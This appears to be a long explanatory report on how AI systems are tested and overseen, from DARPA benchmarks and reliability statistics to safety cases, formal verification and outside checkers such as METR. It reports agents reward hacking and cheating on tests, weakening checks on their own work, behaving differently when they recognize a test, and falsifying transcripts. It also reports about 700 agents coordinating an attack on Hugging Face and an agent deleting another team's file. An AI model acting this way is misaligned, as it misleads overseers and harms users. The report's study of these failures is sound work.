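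### Hidden tests and outside scorers

DARPA also checked AI researchers' work by measuring how well their systems performed. Its speech recognition program of the 1970s set a target of recognizing speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary with less than 10% error, and a Carnegie Mellon system met it. But the competing teams had built systems for different subjects, with different restrictions on what a speaker could say, so their scores were hard to compare. When DARPA expanded speech research in the mid-1980s, it gave the teams a shared task and had their systems scored by the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988.

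The organizers first published the task and the scoring rules. Every team then trained its system on the same recordings and correct transcripts. On a fixed date, the teams received new recordings without transcripts and sent back their systems' transcripts. NIST scored all the results with the same program, and the teams met to compare methods.

The main measure was the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

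If an officer says "send two ships to Pearl Harbor" and the system transcribes it as "send ships to the Pearl Harbor", it has missed one word and added another. That is two errors in six words, an error rate of 33%.

Teams did not know which sentences the test would contain, so they could not pass by preparing for specific ones, as Martin Marietta had prepared for one stretch of road. Carnegie Mellon's researchers on the Navy's shipboard system had worked under a similar restriction by accident. Most had no security clearance, so they built the software with invented data and gave it to the Navy twice a year to test on real data.

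The method spread to other tasks. From 1987, teams in the Message Understanding Conferences built programs to extract facts from naval messages and later from news reports. The organizers scored precision, the share of extracted facts that were correct, and recall, the share of the correct facts that the program found. NIST and DARPA started a similar competition for search engines in 1992. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course fastest, with a time limit of ten hours. The best vehicle covered about 7.5 miles, so DARPA did not award the prize.

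Today's benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, descend partly from these competitions. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a generation of researchers used to test neural networks, came from NIST data. The organizers of the ImageNet image recognition competition kept the answers to the test images hidden, and a neural network's decisive win in 2012 helped start the deep learning boom. Many later benchmarks kept the shared task but dropped the other safeguards. Their creators published the questions and answers, which can end up in a model's training data, and companies ran the tests themselves. In July 2026, NIST moved back toward the older method with a program that grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

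Developers in these competitions did not write the test or calculate their own scores, which are two of the strengths of independent verification. But DARPA used the scores to compare methods and decide which research to fund, and nobody had to set a maximum error rate for putting a system into use.

An average score also counts all errors equally. If a system drops the word "not" from a 100-word order, its error rate is 1%, the same as if it drops "the". Benchmarks rarely include the system's intended users or the equipment around it. They also provide little evidence about rare failures. Suppose a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 uses, and a tester wants 95% confidence that it meets this limit. A system right at the limit has a 0.9999^*n* chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure. That chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials, so the tester needs about that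 many without a failure, all under realistic conditions. A benchmark with 1,000 questions cannot provide that evidence, however hard the questions are.

### How the Pentagon loosened its own rules

The Pentagon began replacing military rules with commercial ones long before frontier models existed. On June 29, 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry ordered the services to specify what a product must achieve and leave the detailed design to the supplier. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), allowed military standards only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver". Perry also wanted to reduce direct oversight by replacing some government testing and inspection with process controls and civilian standards.

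Perry's main reason for cutting military specifications was access to commercial technology. "We cannot afford the cost of a separate defense industrial sector," he said, according to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996). The Pentagon was trying to eliminate more than 30,000 specifications, including those behind 700-page contracts for chocolate-chip cookies, and expected to save nearly $1 billion a year. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) found that the Pentagon had been trying for more than 20 years to rely less on military standards, with modest success.

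Software standards soon changed too. In December 1994, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-498, Military Standard* (1994) merged the Pentagon's standard for weapon software with its standard for information systems, the one DART's developers had used to write their description. Less than four years later, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-498 (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1998) canceled the merged standard in favor of a civilian one, IEEE/EIA 12207.

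The Pentagon also stopped requiring its own programming language, Ada. It had developed the language in the 1970s and required it for new software from 1987, partly to spread good engineering habits, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997). A Pentagon memo that Bassman reposted in *Use of Ada* told officials to buy off-the-shelf software whenever it met their needs and to write only the rest in Ada. In April 1997, another memo ended the requirement and the need for waivers, according to Brown's *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo* (1997).

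Perry's 1994 reform left several checks in place, although the National Academies noted that many people read his memo as an order to scrap military standards. The civilian software standard still covered verification and validation, and NASA based its 2002 guidelines for neural networks on that standard. The law on operational tests for major weapons stayed in force. Perry also let the Navy's director of nuclear propulsion keep choosing the standards for ship reactors, where an accident could be disastrous. But the services lost some useful detail, including the system safety tasks that the Pentagon restored in 2012.

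Off-the-shelf products also came with less evidence. A customer that pays for new software can demand the design documents and watch the tests, while a customer for a finished product often has to examine it from outside. The Pentagon accepted this limited access 25 years before OpenAI announced GPT-2, so AI companies did not impose it. This history gives some support to the idea that funding affects assurance norms, because as commercial firms came to lead in technology, the Pentagon adopted more of their rules to buy their products.

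### Who pays and who approves

Listing funding and approval separately in a table makes them easier to tell apart. Approval here means that someone other than the developer can block a system's use until the evidence is good enough.

| Source of money | Approval needed before use | Little or no approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Weapon software | Military research, such as the self-driving Army vehicle |
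| Private | Airliner software | Consumer software and frontier models |

The need for approval predicts how much a system is checked much better than the source of its funding does. The Pentagon paid for both the Army's experimental vehicle and its weapon software, but demanded much more evidence for the weapons. Private companies pay for both airliner software and chatbots, and the difference in the evidence required is just as large. Weapon software and airliner software have different funders but go through similar reviews. Johnson noted this similarity in the late 1980s, when she compared how NASA, the Air Force and the Federal Aviation Administration checked that developers had followed good practice.

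That is partly true by definition, since an authority that can refuse approval will usually ask for evidence. It is harder to explain why some products need approval at all. Danger is an obvious possible explanation. If it is the main one, rules for frontier models should get stricter as the models become more capable of serious harm, regardless of who funds them.

Funding could still matter indirectly, because a military customer can write an approval requirement into its contract, though it may not use that power. The Transportation Command could have delayed DART until someone had analyzed the risks, but it was preparing for a war and wanted the software. This case weakens the argument that military money by itself brings stricter tests.

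DART also fits the table badly. It began as research, which needed no approval, and then entered operational use without a clear point at which an outsider had to decide whether it was ready. Several of the "prototypes" in the survey by Kelley and colleagues had taken the same route, and frontier models later took it on a far larger scale. AI developers may therefore face light rules partly because the field was treated as research for so long. Neither the source of funding nor the level of danger fully explains those rules.

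The table also doesn't show why AI companies test as much as they do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although the model didn't need outside approval. Fear of lawsuits or damage to its reputation, expected regulation, and the beliefs of its staff could all have contributed. Four categories are too few to separate these causes, particularly because aircraft and weapons are alike in many ways besides needing approval.

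### What the archives could show

DART's test plan and test report, both dated November 16, 1990, would settle much of the argument about it. The plan should show whether the testers set a score the software had to reach, and the report should show whether they found serious faults and released it anyway. The Transportation Command's records could show who approved its use and whether that person had the power to refuse.

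The most useful records on the Pilot's Associate would be the contracts and the results of the final evaluation. If the Air Force set acceptance criteria and ended the project because the software missed them, Khlaaf and Myers West would have a precedent for holding AI to military standards. If the contracts asked only for demonstrations and best efforts, the project would support the view that military-funded AI had few testing standards to lose when funding became commercial.

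Historians could also compare DART with ordinary planning software that the same command bought in the same years. If the ordinary software had to pass independent tests and DART did not, DART was probably exempted because it was AI research. If neither had to, the military was lenient with planning software in general. Classified projects could also change the answer, since a weapon containing AI might have passed a full operational test in the 1980s without leaving a public record.

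## Do the older methods work on general-purpose models?

The older methods work on many systems built around a general-purpose model, if those systems have a stated use and some safeguards that don't depend on the model. They can't show that the model itself almost never fails. Testing alone couldn't show this for ordinary complex software either, so engineers also inspected the design and the code. A model's behavior comes from training data, and engineers can't yet inspect the model in the same way.

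### What testing alone can prove

A tester who knows nothing about a system except its test results can still put an upper limit on how often it fails. If the system fails with probability *p* each time, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next, the chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p* needs enough failure-free trials for that chance to fall to 5%:

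*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For small values of *p*, the number of trials needed is close to 3 ÷ *p*, or about 30,000 for a limit of one failure in 10,000.

The formula gives a minimum number of trials for each safety integrity level in IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial electronic safety systems. The limits below apply to rarely used functions, such as a plant's emergency shutdown.

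| Safety integrity level | Permitted probability of failure per demand | Failure-free trials needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Passing the trials isn't enough to earn a system its level, because the standard also has rules for design and development. A single failure also raises the number of trials needed, to about 47,400 at level 4.

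An AI company can run this many trials. OpenAI ran more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. If the model had completed 54,000 without a failure, the formula would have put its failure probability on such tasks below 1 in 18,000, but OpenAI's monitors flagged some serious misbehavior. Judging the results takes longer than running the tasks. If an expert needed ten minutes for each of 29,956 results, the work would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years for one person. That is expensive but possible. It is much harder to make the trials independent and similar to real use.

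For systems that run continuously, IEC 61508 allows at most one failure per 100 million hours at level 4. To show that a system meets this limit, a tester would need to run it for about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure.

Aviation is stricter still. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years. They also checked whether testers could save time by fixing faults as they found them and projecting the improvement forward. For one experimental program, the projection required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take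 about 340,000 years.

They did find an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can run ten inputs a second, 16 days of testing is enough. Testing an AI tool that officers consult once a month could take much longer, because testers would also have to decide whether each answer was right, which could take days for a military plan.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking how confident a tester should be in software that has never failed. If the software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the tester has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of surviving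 another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing.

Testing also becomes less productive as software improves. Littlewood and Strigini looked at failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time in tests grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and programmers fix them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

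Regulators approved critical software anyway. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it couldn't fully verify that software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 "highly recommends" statistical testing for software at level 4, its highest safety level, while acknowledging that such tests can't easily show very high reliability.

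The gap was filled mostly with evidence about how the developer had worked. Littlewood and Strigini doubted this was enough. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). An AI company that had released ten models without a serious accident would have about a 92% chance of avoiding one with the eleventh. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the eleventh model resembles the first ten.

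Some engineers are more hopeful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the UK's defense laboratory, showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore didn't expect this to be practical for all software, but he warned that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where reliability can be quantified.

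None of this suggests that the military could once prove software was safe. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. A simpler design might fail less often, but a more sophisticated one may protect better against the enemy.

### How a general-purpose model is different

An incomplete specification causes more trouble with AI agents than with ordinary software. Ordinary software may fail by accident in a case its specification omits. An AI agent may also find the gap and exploit it, passing the formal check without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST says that evaluators increasingly have to look for such loopholes in their own test tasks.

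Cheating can greatly inflate a test score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked how 22 models had passed 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have greatly overestimated the models' abilities.

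A partial specification is still possible, like the strict safety requirements Johnson proposed for expert systems. A hospital could require that an AI assistant never change a prescription without a doctor's signature. The hospital could test whether the assistant follows that rule, or enforce it with ordinary software, without specifying what good medical advice is.

The range of possible inputs is harder to deal with. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a reliability figure applies only to the environment in which it was measured, and that engineers had no way to convert it for another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that coding agents' behavior also differs greatly between groups of users. Transluce, the research organization where Zhang works, used an AI judge to examine about 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions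 included a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its work without permission. In Transluce's own sessions, the figure was 0.0%. If that means no cases in 3,671 sessions, the formula puts the true rate below about 0.08%, less than a twentieth of the rate in the public collection. The comparison doesn't explain the gap, since the two groups may have used different models or done different work, but a customer who relied on either figure to estimate the rate in their own sessions could be badly wrong.

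In war, the enemy also changes the inputs on purpose. CSIS notes that most benchmarks use clean data and unambiguous tasks, while a military adversary constantly tries to hide its intentions. A failure rate measured on last month's data may be wrong the first time the enemy tries to deceive the system.

Meeting DO-178C's code coverage targets is weaker evidence that software works correctly when its behavior is learned. A programmer of conventional air-defense software writes an explicit rule that the system must not recommend firing at an aircraft that replies as friendly, but a neural network spreads any such rule across millions or billions of learned numbers. The network runs nearly the same code for every input, so a few test cases could run every statement while testing hardly any of its behavior. It could meet the coverage target and still mistake a friendly jet for a missile.

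Updates then make the test results out of date. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a programmer who fixes one fault may introduce a worse one, so a long record of success before the fix doesn't prove the new version is safe. Developers of ordinary software can at least examine the lines they changed and decide which tests to repeat, but training can change model behavior unrelated to the fault the developer wanted to correct. A company that replaced its model every 75 days would have to judge about 400 results a day to complete the level 4 trials before each replacement.

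Engineers can also get high reliability by combining several unreliable parts. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they should fail together only once in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini reported experiments in which separately written programs gave much less protection than this, partly because difficult inputs tend to make all of them fail. Butler and Finelli also thought developers had no good grounds for assuming independence.

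AI agents can be much less independent, because they can copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent and multiplying its failure rate, even if that rate is low. An AI reviewer gave limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated after the reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

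### When a model recognizes the test

The arithmetic is misleading if a model behaves differently in tests, even if everything else goes right. Suppose a model passes 29,956 trials without a failure, but recognizes 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 2,995 or so trials provide evidence about its behavior in use, and they support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognizes every trial as a test, the results don't support any limit.

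In practice, the tester doesn't know the percentage. The trials that a model fails to recognize may also be unusual, for example shorter or simpler, so they may not be a fair sample of real work.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's copy of the PyPI incident, newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have stopped on the real internet. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition just by assuming that models behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

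Asking a model about its own behavior is little help. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they may have misunderstood the rules. Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects it is being tested, but OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-6 Astra system card that auditors also need methods that don't rely on that reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* goes further, arguing that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of OpenAI's published tests. This is possible, but the same objection would apply to almost any good result, so it is more a reason to want better evidence than evidence against Astra.

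The most promising remedy is to measure real use, as Zhang did, because there is no test for a model to detect. But a failure in real use may hurt someone before anyone counts it. OpenAI's replays of past coding tasks are a compromise between testing and real use.

### What Gray Swan's cheating rates measure

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of its runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, of 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

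The 0.8% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra measures cheating, so it doesn't show that the model reaches safety integrity level 2, which allows a failure rate of up to 1%. The rate leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as an agent honestly giving the wrong drug dose. Cheats also vary in severity. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent assigned to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A cheat in another scenario might do no damage outside the test.

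An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a problem concentrated in one of them. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 has the same 0.8% average as a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating at 25 times the average rate.

The runs also aren't a random sample of real work. According to Faisal, Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, which cover 11 environments, and ran each variant five times. Five runs of the same variant are good evidence about that variant, but they aren't five independent samples of what users do. The uncertainty is large even within the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

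The rate would probably also change with the instructions. Kouremetis found that stricter warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although they increased it in four of the 22 models. If a model recognized 90% of Gray Swan's runs as tests and never cheated in those, a measured rate of 0.8% would mean a rate of 8% in real use. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the published rate doesn't rule it out.

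The figures are much better for comparing models. All 20 faced the same scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, much as the organizers of DARPA's speech competitions withheld the test recordings. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be due to chance. On this evidence, a buyer could reasonably reject the worst model for unsupervised work, but would need to test the best one on the actual job before trusting it.

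### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case can combine test results with other reasons for confidence, so its author doesn't always need a single failure rate for the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained how AI companies and regulators could use safety cases, and what they still had to do before safety cases could inform important decisions. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed four arguments that a developer could make, each with a different weak point.

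| Argument | Main evidence | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause a catastrophe. | Capability evaluations | The model has the ability, or the testers failed to find it. |
| Safeguards would stop the model if it tried. | Attempts to get past the safeguards | The real setting differs from the one tested. |
| The model is able to cause a catastrophe but wouldn't. | Tests of its behavior and study of how it works | The model behaves differently in use. |
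| Trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe. | The advisers' record | The advisers share the model's faults. |

The first argument is the simplest, but developers are losing the ability to make it as models improve. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, so the company can't argue that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It has to rely on safeguards, the model's good behavior, or both.

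In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues applied the argument from safeguards to an imaginary agent that works inside an AI company and might try to send out secret data. A red team builds models to try to steal the data from a copy of the company's systems, and the developer measures how often they succeed. To rely on the result, the developer must show that the red team drew out its models' full ability to steal data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that the estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. OpenAI's DNS gap in September 2026 was a failure on the second point.

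In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, mostly at the University of York, start from the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the technical evidence to the social and ethical questions, so that a reader can trace who is responsible for what. A grounded one keeps established safety engineering practices, including attention to the setting and more work where the risk is greater. Habli and colleagues apply this approach to both narrow AI and general-purpose models, and they want a frontier model's dangerous abilities addressed within the wider safety case.

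For the hospital assistant, a BIG argument could cover the ward, the nurses, the screen and the rule that a doctor must sign every prescription. It could justify using an unreliable model if the other safeguards caught its errors. But it lacks enough evidence when the system depends on the model being right and nobody else can check in time, as would be the case for a crew with six seconds to decide whether to fire.

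The proposals suit different decisions. A hospital choosing a product needs an argument about its own wards, which the BIG argument provides. A developer deciding whether to release a model to everyone can't describe every setting where it will be used, so it needs a general argument like those of Clymer and colleagues. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed for training runs lie between the two, because they cover a general-purpose model in a known setting.

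Combining several kinds of evidence helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good development record and a long period without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

### Cheaper proofs and what they cover

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, rather than a sample of test runs, to show that a program has a certain property for every permitted input. An engineer writes the proof, and a computer checks each step. For a long time, the method took too much labor to use on most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

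AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the formal verification firm Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. One proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The seL4 proof covered much more of what the software is supposed to do, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable. Even so, human experts alone could not have proved useful properties of more than a hundred libraries in one project.

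Writing the specification is now the slower part of formal verification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 turn one of the company's software kits into a formal model, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They work for a company that sells verification, but they seem right to caution that a checked proof covers only the formal model and the specification. If the specification leaves out a requirement, the program can be unsafe even when the proof is correct.

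A proof about the code that runs a language model doesn't extend to the model itself. The code is a fairly simple program that computes answers using billions of learned numbers. Engineers could prove that the program does the arithmetic correctly. But that proof would hold for both a model that gives sound medical advice and one that gives lethal advice, because the two would run on the same program and differ only in their numbers.

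Researchers can prove some things about a neural network's behavior when the network is small and the requirement is exact. Katz and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. One requirement was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. An engineer can state that in terms of distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has stated "gives sound medical advice" that exactly, and frontier models are vastly larger.

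Proofs are still useful for the safeguards. For the air-defense battery, an engineer could prove that the lock blocks every recommendation to fire when the transponder sends a friendly reply, whatever the classifier outputs. NASA took a similar approach with its F-15, although it relied on tests and fixed limits instead of a full proof. As such proofs become easier to produce, more developers could build systems that limit the damage from a model's worst answer.

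Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real ones. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, proving that the isolation software worked as designed would not have revealed the internet connection. Someone would also have had to check for one.

### What would settle the question

The best test would be to predict a failure rate and compare it with what happens later. For an AI system that drafts an army's supply requests, testers would define a failure, draw trials from real past requests and publish a predicted failure rate. Once the system was in use, people who didn't know the prediction would check a random sample of its work. If testers predicted one failure in 1,000 and the checkers found 30 in 3,000, the prediction would be too low by a factor of ten.

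Littlewood and Strigini reported that some companies had made such predictions successfully for ordinary software, using tests that matched how the software was later used. If the predictions also held for several AI systems, even after the developer replaced the model, the older methods would have passed a fair test. If the predictions held only until the first update, engineers would know that they had to repeat the trials for every version.

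Such comparisons need a count of uses as well as failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many times people used the agents safely.

To find out how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, a company could give the model the same tasks in its usual test environment and mixed into its ordinary work. A large difference in behavior would show that the usual tests were misleading. The mixed-in tasks would have to be harmless and hard to distinguish from real ones.

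Developers' claim that capability evaluations work for all uses can be checked in a similar way. Before a release, evaluators would list the dangerous tasks they had concluded the model couldn't do. The company would then record every case in which a user got the model to do one of them. A few clear cases would seriously weaken the claim. A long period without any would support it only if the company had looked hard for misuse. Most of the records needed for this check belong to the developers and their customers.

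## Who checks the developer, and can they stop a release?

No outside checker in the United States can stop a company from releasing a frontier model. Some checkers get extensive access, including to models the public will never see, but the company nearly always decides whether to grant it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a company withdraw a model from the European market.

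IEEE 1012, the usual standard for independent verification, defines a checker's independence as technical, managerial and financial. A developer can still easily ignore a checker that is independent in all three ways, so it also matters whether the checker can publish its findings or block a release. The Pentagon's operational test office, for example, can't veto a weapon but reports its findings to Congress.

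The main organizations that check AI developers include two government testers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, took on a similar role under an executive order in June 2026.

| Checker | Access to unreleased models | Who pays | May it publish? | Can it block a release? |
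|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | By agreement with each company | Donors, plus a small European government contract | Yes, but companies can withhold non-public information | No |
| UK AISI | By agreement | British government | Yes, within confidentiality terms | No |
| CAISI | By agreement | US government | Yes, within confidentiality terms | No |
| NSA | By agreement | US government | Its benchmarks are classified, but it may share results with developers | No |
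| Auditors under the White House Accord | Whatever the company's contract allows | The company | The accord sets no public reporting duty | No |
| European Commission | By legal demand if necessary | European Union | Yes, except for trade secrets and other confidential information | Yes, in the EU |

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, is financially well insulated from the developers it checks. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, including about $400,000 worth to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

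METR couldn't pay salaries with those credits, but the investigation depended on them. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to give much of the reading to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could have slowed the work by limiting how fast METR could use its models, but it set unusually high limits.

OpenAI's control over the investigation was a bigger problem. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could cover and put its own investigation and planned fixes out of scope. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to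 METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The investigators, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, did their own analysis, but of data that OpenAI had collected. They first spent two days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI later invited them back twice. The second invitation came because they had complained that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set. This was generous of OpenAI, but the investigators needed its permission because they had no legal right to the records.

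The investigation was still useful. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also found that some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and detected small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. The models, as well as the company, could therefore have misled a checker that relied on transcripts alone.

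METR acknowledged in a footnote that it needs good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stood by its conclusions. Air accident investigators don't have this worry, because airlines can't refuse an investigation.

METR got better terms for a broader study that it published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public evidence about the risk of agents causing harm inside the companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR said they had no editorial control. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argued for repeating these company-wide assessments periodically instead of checking one model when it is released.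 Such assessments would also cover models that a company never releases.

None of this makes METR an auditor. METR said in an earlier statement that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. When it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report in 2025, it had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith.

Some other evaluators are less independent because they also sell services to developers. Irregular, for example, built the faulty test environment from which Anthropic's models reached the internet, so the company would have had a conflict of interest in investigating what went wrong.

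### Government testers without government powers

The British government started UK AISI in 2023 with £100 million. The institute has public funding and its own technical staff, so it doesn't rely on developers for either. But companies give it access to unreleased models voluntarily, and its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that it is not a regulator and that developers remain responsible for release decisions. The government has also signed partnership agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. These agreements give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though they don't show that ministers have influenced any test.

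UK AISI also donates to METR and partners with it. If both assessed a model favorably, their agreement would be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two organizations without such ties.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department that scored DARPA's speech recognition competitions. As the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in the government for testing. Companies don't pay for its work, but the Commerce Department is also responsible for promoting American business.

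In 2024, Anthropic voluntarily let the American and British AI safety institutes jointly test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic could use the results when deciding whether to release the model. The institutes published their findings about four weeks after the release, so customers could not use them when deciding whether to adopt the model before then.

### The June 2026 executive order

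President Trump gave the NSA its new role on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order covers only one kind of danger, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The process works in four steps:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks and a threshold score.
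2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

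The order explicitly does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for a new model. If the NSA found that a model could break into a power company, the developer could still release it the next day. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Even 30 days is a lot to ask of a developer in a hurry, since it would have taken up 40% of the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

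Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order directs the agency to build its benchmarks whether or not they take part. That is probably right for models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any customer could. To test an unreleased model, the NSA needs the developer's permission, and the order gives it no way to compel access.

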